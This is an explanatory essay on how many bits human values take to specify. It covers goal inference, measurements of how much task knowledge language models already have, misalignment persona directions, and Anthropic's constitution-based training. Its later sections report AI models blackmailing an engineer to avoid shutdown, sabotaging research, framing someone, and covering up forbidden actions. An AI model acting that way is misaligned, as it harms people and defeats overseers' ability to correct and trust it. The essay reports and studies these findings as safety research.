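Most people would choose the explanation in the top row. The next three are absurd, but their descriptions are about as short as possible. Any planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour already contain a description of it, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. A few lines of code can turn that description into any of the three absurd explanations, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than they are.

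The explanation in the bottom row comes from putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The signs cancel, so the man's behaviour is the same, and the length of the description hardly changes. But a system that adopted this explanation would try to make him ill.

These results apply to what Mindermann and Armstrong call "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or choosing the highest-scoring action take little code. They point out that the results would fail in a language that had the right explanation built in as a single symbol. A human-like prior may work a little like such a language, because people find the top row obvious.

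Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a complete version would have to specify each bias precisely. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much that person will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures and individuals. And after thousands of years of thought about human rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes.

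Critics reply that these arguments show only that the sensible explanation is long. A description of the behaviour might be just as long, and the shortest way to generate the behaviour might be to run the person's real planner on their real goals. In that case, the absurd explanations would contain the sensible one plus a little extra code, and a strict preference for simplicity would choose correctly. They add that the same argument would count against physics. One could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet physicists find the laws by looking for simple theories.

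Defenders of the result answer that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and that a preference for simplicity can also help predict what a person will do. Dividing the behaviour into goals and mistakes is an additional step that no prediction can test. This matters because a pair of minus signs that cancel out is harmless in physics, but in the reversed explanation it turns helping someone into harming them. Another critic doubts that people have anything like a single reward function in their heads. If they don't, the shortest account of their behaviour might not divide into goals and planning.

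Mindermann and Armstrong propose giving the system some "normative assumptions" about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, the system might assume that people usually choose what they want when a choice is easy and they have time to think, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. These assumptions are part of the human prior, and for an AI system that lacks them, K(h|a) includes the bits needed to specify them.

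Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. What someone says is also behaviour, and the system needs some reason to believe that people are usually sincere and know what they want. Looking at how a person makes decisions might help. An appendix to the paper describes a poker player who stays in a hand. She might want to win money and think she has the better cards, or want to flatter her opponent and think she will lose. Her reasoning could show which explanation is right, but only to someone who knows what its parts represent.

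The result doesn't show that the assumptions would take many bits. Two bits could rule out the three absurd explanations in the table. Others almost as absurd would take their place, and somebody who excluded them one at a time might end up writing out the sensible explanation in full. But a well-chosen assumption could exclude many at once.

### Why the published guesses differ

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives a range of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes for a system that people could trust to start learning the rest. The low end is based on a hypothetical system that reads about ten books of a thousand pages each on keeping one species in a zoo, and ten more on veterinary medicine. Together they come to around 100 megabytes, or up to a gigabyte with plenty of pictures. The post has a similar figure for parenting. A few good books, or about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference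 to how well someone raises a child, so the post's guess for everything a parent has learned is about ten times as much, or 100 megabytes.

This level of precision is modest. The post acknowledges that zoo animals don't have a great quality of life, but argues that people could tell the system what was wrong and the system could improve. It doesn't estimate the size of a finished model of human values, which it says "might be truly vast" in any usable form.

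A commenter in another online discussion guesses that a guide to keeping humans alive would take only kilobytes to megabytes. The guide is for imagined alien zookeepers who already understand the biochemistry of life on Earth, are at least as capable as a very advanced AI system, and can learn everything else by observation. Another participant suggests a single textbook or even a long chapter. At 3,000 characters a page, a thousand-page textbook is 3 megabytes and a 50-page chapter is 150 kilobytes, so both fall within the first commenter's range.

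These guesses look less contradictory next to what each one assumes:

| What the description contains | Who reads it | What the reader can then do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankena's list of things people value | An English-speaking adult | Get a fair outline of human concerns | 600 bytes |
| A guide to keeping humans | A very capable system that can learn the rest | Keep people alive | Kilobytes to megabytes |
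| Sixty years of diaries | Someone with an average human brain | Work out much of what one person is like | Under 2 megabytes |
| Books on care and medicine | A system with a language model | Look after people about as well as a zoo looks after animals | About 100 megabytes |
| Genomes and basic biochemistry | A computer with almost unlimited power | Simulate people and study their values | About 10 gigabytes |
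| A hundred books on each of a hundred subjects | A system with a language model | Draw on detailed knowledge of how to treat people | 100 gigabytes to a terabyte |

The genomes take up less space than the library but would let the reader study human values in far more detail, because the computer that reads them would do a huge amount of computation. The diaries are shorter than the books on care and medicine because their reader already knows what it's like to be a person.

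The library also takes far fewer bits to specify if the system already has the books. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests giving the system a bibliography of trusted sources instead of the text. Suppose the system has 100 million numbered books, including the 10,000 in the library. Picking out one takes about 27 bits, so picking out all 10,000 takes about 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes. That is about three million times less than the 100 gigabytes needed to supply the text.

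Precision is harder to compare, because a percentage doesn't show which parts are wrong. By the post's guess, even bad parents get about 90% of parenting right, and a good parent gets 99% right where a perfect one gets 99.9%. But the post also describes a hypothetical doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook and believes that large doses of strychnine cure a cold. A short specification that gets the most important things right could therefore be safer than a much longer one that gets one of them fatally wrong.

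### For whom are human values small?

Some people think K(h|a) is small for any capable learner. They point out that simple, general machine learning methods, given enough computing power, have repeatedly outperformed elaborate ones. If evolution also found a simple method, the brain may have few quirks that matter for learning values. A capable learner could also work out some values from general facts. For instance, it could predict that any species produced by natural selection would object to being wiped out.

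What the brain does may also be much simpler than how it does it. Byrnes gives the example of a group of nerve cells in crustaceans that has an extremely complicated mechanism but only produces a rhythm, which a programmer could generate with one line of code. If the same is true of the circuits behind human values, describing what they do could take far fewer bits than describing how they work.

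Much of the evidence for this view comes from systems that learned from human data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was bad at multiplication, as people are, and one writer takes this as a sign that brains and neural networks learn in similar ways. But GPT-3 had learned from text that people wrote, so we can't infer from its resemblance to people what a learner without such text would be like. Kolmogorov's figure of a few hundred bits doesn't answer the question either, because he was comparing formal languages, none of which had to describe human drives.

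Others think that human values take little information to learn only if the learner is human. When someone finds a song beautiful or a joke cruel, the judgement depends on machinery in the brain that nobody can write down. Other people can use their own similar machinery to predict the judgement, but a different kind of learner sees only the judgements. It might copy them in familiar cases and make worse and worse mistakes in unfamiliar ones. Mindermann and Armstrong's result supports part of this view, because it shows that people interpret behaviour using assumptions they can't learn from behaviour alone.

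One reply is that people can only care about things they can comprehend, so the limits of human thought also limit how complicated human values can be. A system may also not need to know every value judgment people would make. To avoid damaging what they care about, it might need to know that they enjoy music and want to keep choosing it for themselves, but not which songs are good. This less precise specification could be much shorter.

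An intermediate view is that human values are small for any learner trained on enough human data, because it gets much of the human prior from training and the specification doesn't have to include it. The comment about "relative complexity" under *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* takes this view, and so does the post when it doesn't count a future language model towards the specification's length. People constantly write about each other's mistakes, motives and regrets, so training data also contains information that a bare record of actions would lack. A learner could pick up people's usual assumptions about rationality from this writing, though it would still need some reason to use them when deciding what people really want.

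On this view, getting the human prior into a model still takes training data and computing power. A developer who already has a trained model can leave the prior out when estimating what remains to be added, but someone who wants to know how complex human values are has to count it.

The view could fail if human data leaves out too much of the human prior, or if the learner forms concepts that match people's in ordinary cases but not in new ones. Researchers can test part of this by measuring how many extra bits a trained language model needs before its judgments match people's.

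## How much of the human prior does a language model already have?

A language model starts with random weights and learns to predict text that people wrote, so most of what it shares with a human reader must come from that text or from later training. Researchers can measure how much it has learned by choosing a task that people can do and counting the bits they must add before the model can do it too. If a few thousand bits are enough, the model already had nearly everything else the task requires. Researchers have made such counts for school mathematics, translation and following instructions, though apparently not for moral judgements.

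### Counting the bits a model still needs

The most direct measurements come from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose definition of task complexity also fits value specifications. They estimate C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on a task T when it can use a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the number of bits this saves:

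I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

For example, if the shortest program is a billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model contains all but 5,000 of those bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted to make sense of the "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a language model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it what kind of answer to give. Supporters had pointed out that a model can learn a new task from a few examples, from changes to a few of its numbers, or from a good prompt alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned each of these observations into a way of building short programs:

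- The program contains some compressed training examples. It decompresses them, trains the model on them, and then uses the trained model to do the task.
- The program contains an adapter, a small set of added numbers that changes the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.
- The program contains a compressed prompt, which it puts in front of every question. The prompt holds a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.

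The model also compresses the message, so text to which it assigns high probability takes very few bits to encode. A good prior therefore saves bits both when the model decodes the message and when it acts on it.

The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of its compressed examples, adapter or prompt. It doesn't include the work of finding the program. A researcher can train an adapter on hundreds of thousands of examples and count only the adapter, just as the phone's owner could spend all day choosing a song and still send a 20-bit number.

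### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models with published training data: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. After pretraining alone, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), slightly shorter than Frankena's list of things people value, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

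Most of those bits may be overhead. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompt program, as most of the shortest ones were, only 654 bits (about 82 bytes) were left for the prompt. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic. The prompt presumably indicates what sort of text should come next, because a model trained only to continue text might follow a maths problem with another problem instead of a solution.

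A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one small photo, raised the same model's score to 78.4%. This was only 6 percentage points higher than with the first program, which was 275 times shorter, and even the longest programs did little better. If the same is true of human values, a specification that agrees with people most of the time could be very short, but one that is almost never wrong could be hundreds of times longer.

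The results for translation were similar. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a scale of how closely a French translation matches a human one. The test of instruction following used rules that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas".

To find out how much of this depended on pretraining, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to models at different stages of training. These are the best scores they could reach with a program of any length they tried:

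| Model | School maths | Following instructions | Program length at which scores level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B with random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% | No program did better |
| Olmo3-7B after pretraining | 67.6% | 68.5% | 625 kilobytes for maths, 3.1 megabytes for instructions |
| SmolLM3 after pretraining | 58.4% | 49.6% | 6.2 gigabytes for maths |
| SmolLM3 after post-training | 82.8% | 70.5% | About 1.25 kilobytes |

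The model with random weights is the closest thing in these experiments to a learner without a human-like prior. It gained almost nothing from training that took the pretrained model to 67.6%, although the full training set contained 395,000 example problems. The 26.6% score for instructions is less impressive than it looks, because a text can follow an instruction to avoid commas without making sense.

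There must be a program that makes the random model do much better, since a program could ignore the random weights and contain a complete set of pretrained ones. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take 14 gigabytes. Lacking the prior therefore adds at most about 14 gigabytes to the program needed to reach this score on this task. It could add far less if someone found a shorter program that solves school maths problems.

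### Why one model needed six gigabytes

The program for SmolLM3 takes up 6.2 gigabytes because it replaces the whole model with a version that has had more training, and 3 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 6 gigabytes. Its size therefore doesn't contradict the idea that a pretrained model needs only a short message.

A much shorter program could probably get about the same score. The new weights came from training on the example problems, which the model can compress to about 30 million bits. A program that contained the compressed problems and repeated the training should end up with much the same weights, although it would take far longer to run. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a similar comparison to criticise an earlier estimate, which had compressed the changes from further training to about 1 bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times as many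 as the compressed problems take.

After post-training, a program longer than about 10,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte, gave SmolLM3 almost no further advantage. A program that short is enough only because the model had already learned from 37.5 billion different tokens of post-training data, or about 150 gigabytes.

Some of that data also closely resembled the tests. The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included material based on the training problems for GSM8K, and instructions with the same kinds of rules as the other test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the short programs. The programs are still short, but they don't show that the models already had most of what other tasks would require.

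### Thirteen numbers

An even smaller change can improve a model that has already had post-training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the GSM8K score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%, and training only one raised it about 4 percentage points above the original.

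A common kind of adapter, called LoRA, adds at least 3 million numbers to a model of about this size. Morris and colleagues (Morris also led the experiments on how much language models memorise) found a way to control large changes with far fewer. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables, or matrices. If W is one of these, the new version is:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from W and describe the strongest patterns in how W turns inputs into outputs. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, each of which adjusts a huge number of weights at once. Many weight matrices throughout the model can share these numbers.

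The 26 bytes are not comparable with the 545-byte program for Olmo3, because they leave out the code that applies the 13 numbers to the weights. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the script for an ordinary adapter took 1,047 bytes, about forty times as much as the 13 numbers. With code like this included, the 13-number program would probably be about twice as long as the one for Olmo3.

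The result also depended on how the model learned. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each problem several times and got a reward when its final answer was exactly right. When they trained it to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. A reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution also contains many details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, which the model can't distinguish from the parts that do.

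The rewards could have given the model at most 90,000 bits of information. The model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts each time, which makes 90,000 attempts, and a reward that is either given or withheld carries at most 1 bit. The 13 numbers could store no more than 208 of those bits. The child who received 657,000 signs of approval or disapproval by the age of 18 got over seven times as many pieces of feedback as the model. A learner with a suitable prior can evidently improve a lot while keeping very little of the feedback it gets.

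Morris and colleagues suggest that so few bits could make such a difference because the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and training may have changed only its style, for instance by getting it to write longer solutions. In a second test setup they report, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any of their training. Another set of 13 numbers, trained on harder problems, raised this to 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points, compared with 15 in the first setup. The way a test presents its questions can apparently help the model in some of the same ways as an adapter.

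The gains were larger on competition problems. On a set from AIME, an American contest for strong school students, the score rose from 3.3% to 16%. The average across six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Retraining all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so training just 13 numbers gave about two thirds of that improvement.

### The same lesson for Qwen and Llama

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama models. In general, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. A Llama model reached 85% with 500 trained numbers, or 1 kilobyte, and barely improved with fewer than five. With 3 billion weights and 100 trained numbers, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama averaged 60%.

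The task, scoring and method were the same, so the difference must come from the models. This is a measured example of a description that needs more bits for one model than for another. But the gap is small in absolute terms, since ten times 208 bits is about 2,000 bits, and even the 500 numbers come to 8,000. The invariance theorem would allow a much larger gap, because the most obvious way to make a Llama model respond like Qwen is to send it all of Qwen's weights, about 15 gigabytes.

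Qwen and Llama both learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may already have much in common. Comparing them can't show how many bits a learner would need if it had never seen anything people wrote. The random version of Olmo3 is a better stand-in for such a learner.

Nobody knows exactly why Qwen needs fewer numbers. Morris and colleagues mention differences in design and training, and the possibility that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining. Even if it did, its description of the task is still short, because log2(1/p) is small whenever a model gives the right answers a high probability, whatever the reason. But results on familiar problems are less useful for predicting how a model will do on new ones. A model that has read thousands of discussions of whether to divert a runaway trolley might need very few bits to agree with people about trolleys, and many more for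 a situation nobody has written about.

Larger models usually needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of their best score. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights will need only a handful for many tasks. If so, the message gets shorter as the model gets bigger, even though the model and the message together take up more space. But they tested the models only on mathematics, and they say the results may not carry over to science or creative writing.

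### What the lengths can't settle

These lengths are all upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining two of their methods. They trained the model on a few examples, recorded how each batch changed the weights, and then trained a small set of numbers to strengthen some of these changes and weaken others. After many attempts, they couldn't improve on their earlier programs. They don't know whether those programs were already close to the shortest possible or whether this way of combining the methods just doesn't work.

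They also treated all Python libraries as part of the computer, so their program lengths leave out the code that runs a language model. This is reasonable for comparing programs that use the same libraries, and they took care not to hide parts of a program in a library. But the omission matters more when the programs are so short. Kolmogorov expected a change of language to change a program's length by a few hundred bits, which could be as much as the whole prompt in the 4,358-bit program.

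The largest gap concerns C(T_δ), the length without a model. Nobody can measure it by looking for short programs, because nobody knows how to write a good program for these tasks from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can prove only that it lies between two limits:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a small constant

Without being given a model, the shortest program that scores 72.2% on school maths is at most about 51 gigabytes, because a program could simply contain the whole model. The larger Olmo3 has 32 billion weights, which take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and ordinary file compression reduces this by about a fifth. The lower limit isn't informative, because nobody knows the shortest program that uses the model either. The experiments show that someone who has the model needs to add very little, but not how much of the model the task uses.

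These tasks are also easier to score than values. A maths problem has one right answer, and a computer can check a text for commas. Wrong answers in a maths test also matter about equally, unlike mistakes about values.

### A direction for goodness

The experiments that come closest to values concern "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad code or false medical advice, starts to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects too. OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o by breaking the model's internal activity down into features, each a direction in that activity. Several features for a "misaligned persona" became more active after the harmful training. Pushing the activity along the direction of the most influential feature made the model's answers more malicious, and pushing it the opposite way made them less so.

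*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a similar direction in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Removing it nearly eliminated the malicious answers, and a direction found in one misaligned version of the model also worked on versions trained on different data. The paper cautions against a simple reading of this result, because a very small adapter that also caused misalignment had learned a direction almost unrelated to the main one, with a similarity of 0.04, where 1 means the directions are the same.

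Beren Millidge, who writes about machine learning and neuroscience and posts as beren, cited such experiments as a sign that values are low-dimensional in the 2026 discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. He also wrote *Computational anatomy of human values*. The reply about explaining elephants to an alien with a single number was a response to his comment.

The song library lets us put rough figures on this. Suppose someone has a numbered list of a million features in a model. Picking out the one for goodness takes 20 bits, and a 16-bit number can set its strength, so 36 bits would be enough to make the model behave better or worse. Without the list, one could write out the feature's direction. If the model's activity has 5,000 dimensions, that takes 5,000 numbers, or 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A reader would still need the model to interpret those numbers.

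Millidge accepted most of this and suggested that the direction only gives a scale from bad to good. The model's learned concept of goodness might be in the weights that the direction activates, because these connect goodness with everything else the model represents. Millidge's 8-gigabyte limit counts all the weights of a fairly small model, so it rests on the same reasoning as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' upper limit.

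Millidge would like to know what fraction of the model's weights deals with goodness, and regards this as the concept's real encoding length. If the answer were 1%, the concept would take 80 megabytes. But those weights would presumably work only together with others that represent pain, promises, children and much else, so this would also be a conditional length, for a reader that already has the other 99% of the model. Both sides can still agree with a commenter who accepted the elephant argument that the description of each dimension can be long, but not arbitrarily long.

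### Counting directions instead of bits

Some studies of preferences report small numbers, but these are numbers of dimensions rather than bits. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites one study that compared a language model's activity before and after training on human preferences. Four components of the difference reproduced nearly all of the training's effect, although they accounted for only about 15% of the total variation. Another study it cites split people's preferences into 2,048 components, ordered by how much they vary. Among the first 100, most of those that worked well were in the first 40.

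As an invented example, if 40 components were enough to describe one person's preferences, and each needed a number with 256 possible values, the description would take 320 bits. Such a study could measure the actual number. The 320 bits would distinguish one person from another for a reader that already has the components, but they wouldn't include a description of the components, which come from a model trained on large amounts of human writing.

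The essay suggests a test of how many dimensions people's values have. Researchers would ask someone to choose between pairs of options and measure how quickly their predictions of the person's next choice improved. If there were about ten dimensions, predictions should improve quickly at first and level off after around 150 choices. Each choice gives at most 1 bit, so 150 bits would capture most of what can be predicted about that person's answers. Millidge similarly expects fewer than ten factors to explain much of the variation in how people rank actions. The result would help anyone who wants to adapt a model to different people, but researchers would learn little from it about the size of the values people share.

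### Which rules a model finds natural

A model's prior also affects how it extends a few examples to new cases, and emergent misalignment gives some direct evidence of this. A model trained on harmful data could learn to do harm only in the kind of case it has seen, or to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow behavior, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient.

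These models' prior apparently gives "behave badly" a higher probability than "give dangerous medical advice and behave well otherwise", so the broader rule takes fewer bits to pick out. Many people would similarly expect a doctor who deliberately harmed patients to behave badly in other ways, and wouldn't trust that doctor with their money. On this point the models' prior seems to resemble the human one. Millidge hopes the same tendency could produce "emergent alignment", where a model that learns to behave well in many situations goes on to behave well in others.

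In a preregistered survey, experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects. If experts can't guess how a model will generalise from bad medical advice, they probably can't guess how closely its prior matches the human one on subtler questions, so researchers would have to measure the match.

### A test for values

No published study seems to have measured the length of the shortest program that makes a language model match people's moral judgements or preferences. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method could be used for this with little change. Researchers could collect people's verdicts on thousands of situations, set some aside for testing, and look for the shortest prompt, adapter or set of examples that brings a pretrained model to a given level of agreement. Repeating the search on a model with random weights would again show what happens without a prior.

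A second, equally useful comparison would be between human values and an arbitrary alien morality with no trace in human writing. Millidge argues that language models already understand human values very well as people express them in words, so later training only has to give those values priority. With an alien morality, training would also have to teach the content. Researchers could invent one and measure how many bits a model needs to learn it. If human verdicts took 10,000 bits and an invented code of similar complexity took 10 million, the difference would roughly measure how much the model had already learned from human text.

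The invented moral code would have to be quite strange. A rule such as "do the opposite of what people approve of" would take hardly more bits to specify than human morality, because the model could reuse its concept of human approval and reverse the answer. Completely random verdicts would not work either, because they would take about 1 bit per situation for any reader, human or not, and would have no pattern to generalise to new cases.

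Researchers would also need to separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, where critics expect people and models to differ. One argument is that a person who meets a completely new possibility can keep consulting their social instincts, while an AI system might form a preference almost at random. Millidge replies that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases. The models' moral intuitions come from some mixture of similar situations in their training text, people's discussions of morality, and post-training based on a written constitution.

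This disagreement stems from another about where human morality comes from. If it comes mostly from inborn social instincts, text may leave out much of what people use to judge a new case. Millidge thinks culture and deliberate reasoning contribute more to it than instinct does. For most of history, people with our instincts saw slaves suffer every day, and hardly anyone objected. Concern for all beings everywhere is a recent idea that few people would have arrived at by instinct. Culture of this kind is largely written down, so a language model could have learned much of it.

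Millidge admits that some situations will be new in a deeper sense, as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian, and doubts that people themselves handle such changes well. An Egyptian might be appalled that hardly anyone now worships the sun god Ra. No experiment could score a model on such situations, because there would be no agreed human verdict to compare with its answers. The experiment could still measure how many bits a model needs to match the judgements people make today about situations they can already imagine.

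## Does a short specification make human values an easy target?

Language models have already learned most of the words people use to talk about right and wrong, so a developer can describe the values a model should have in ordinary prose. Anthropic does this for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, explains the reasons for them, and directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at 20,000 words in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is about 120 kilobytes, or a twelfth of the 1.5-megabyte estimate for a native language. At Shannon's rate of 1 bit per letter, conveying the text to a reader who knows English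 well would take only about 15 kilobytes.

If a model can learn good values from a text this short, human values look like an easy target. The comparison isn't exact, because the constitution describes what one company wants from an AI system, and part of it explains the context in which Claude works. It also doesn't come with a score or a range of situations. But it does try to put values into words for a reader that has already learned from human writing, and the results so far are fairly encouraging. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long, well-informed reflection and what a typical human would want, but is still very worried about future models.

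### From a text to behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 out of this behaviour. They measured how often it took the harmful option in three kinds of dilemma, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

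| Extra training data | Amount of data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right choice in nearly the same situation as the test made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for those choices helped much more. Training on examples of an AI giving advice in an ordinary chat worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the AI giving the advice faced no temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had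 learned something more general than how to pass the test.

Claude wrote the advice with the help of the constitution. For each section of the constitution, the process generated a related, difficult request for help and a draft response. Claude then rewrote the response to fit the section as closely as possible. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the trained model still made the harmful choice 19% of the time.

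They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the constitution doesn't mention the test and the stories weren't written to resemble it. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

At about 4 bytes per token, the advice comes to 12 megabytes, a hundred times the length of the constitution. The specification isn't a hundred times longer, though, because a short program could contain the constitution and instructions for turning it into advice, which Claude could then follow. But the specification's length doesn't reflect how hard it was to find. Kutasov and colleagues had to try many alternatives to what had seemed an obvious choice of training data, thousands of correct refusals, before they found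 one that worked so much better.

### Wrong values can be just as short

A message of n bits can be any of 2^n strings. Even 33 bits, enough to pick out one living person, allow 8.6 billion possibilities, so a developer who guessed a short specification at random would almost certainly get it wrong. Training can do far better than guessing because it uses data to rule out alternatives. When several alternatives fit the data equally well, which one the model learns depends on its inductive biases and the training method.

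This matters more because harmful values often don't take many more bits to describe than good ones. As Mindermann and Armstrong pointed out, reversing a set of goals takes only a minus sign. The human writing that models learn from also describes many villains, so a prior that makes kindness easy to specify probably does the same for cruelty.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied how training can bring out a harmful character of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 6,000 answers to ordinary coding requests. The code contained security flaws that the answers did not mention. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code and used another language model to judge its answers.

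A model trained with a LoRA adapter gave coherent, misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. Training all of the model's weights on the same data produced a rate of only 0.3%. The first version had learned a broadly harmful persona, while the second had mostly just learned to write insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the persona as a shortcut. An adapter can change the weights only in restricted ways, and bringing out a character the model has already learned is an efficient way to make insecure code more likely. Training that changes every weight is flexible enough to instill the coding habit without the persona. If they are right, forcing a change to be simple can make the result worse.

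Changing all the weights isn't a reliable safeguard, though. When Drake and Eberstadt did this with openly harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, about 19% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They tried to prevent this by pushing the model's activity away from the persona's direction during training, but the share rose to about 28%. In a smaller Qwen model, it rose from about 24% to 50%. Pushing the activity in random directions had no such effect.

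They also took the persona's direction from one model and added it to another that had only pretraining in common with the first. This made 2.8% of the answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, which suggests that the models had learned at least part of the persona before any training on harmful data.

The contrast between the two training methods may not hold for other model families, which Drake and Eberstadt didn't test. The methods also used different learning rates, so the number of weights that could change wasn't the only difference between them. But the experiment shows that the same examples can lead to different values in the same model. A developer who knows that the right values have a short description still has to find out which values training will produce.

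A text can settle questions that examples of behaviour leave open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of intended behaviour before giving them examples of that behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

### Knowing the rules and following them

A model may be able to predict what its constitution implies without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for signs of this in their experimental models. The models that remembered more facts from the constitution also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about it and to blackmail less often, so the training had done more than teach them to recite the text.

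However, it hadn't fully connected the text to the model's behaviour. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the story had a different name. The researchers suspect that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect from AIs in fiction.

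The missing instruction could in principle be as short as "act like this everywhere", but training always happens in particular situations. At the time of Claude 4, most of Anthropic's safety training used ordinary chats, and the model had little practice at behaving well while using software tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap explains most of the blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

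That explanation suggests that broader training can solve the problem, but later experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Since Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had been using the methods Kutasov and colleagues describe, so the remark isn't only about older, cruder training.

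A good result on a narrow test can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on such dilemmas, did about as well on the test. But in situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The systems didn't necessarily misunderstand human values. A system could know that people would object and still have learned to put finishing the task first, and a longer specification wouldn't help with that.

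### Are the last bits minor or fatal?

A short specification is useful only if it's precise enough. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* repeats Yudkowsky's analogy that dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly won't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend. On this view, a description of human values that is 99.9% correct could still lead to a terrible outcome.

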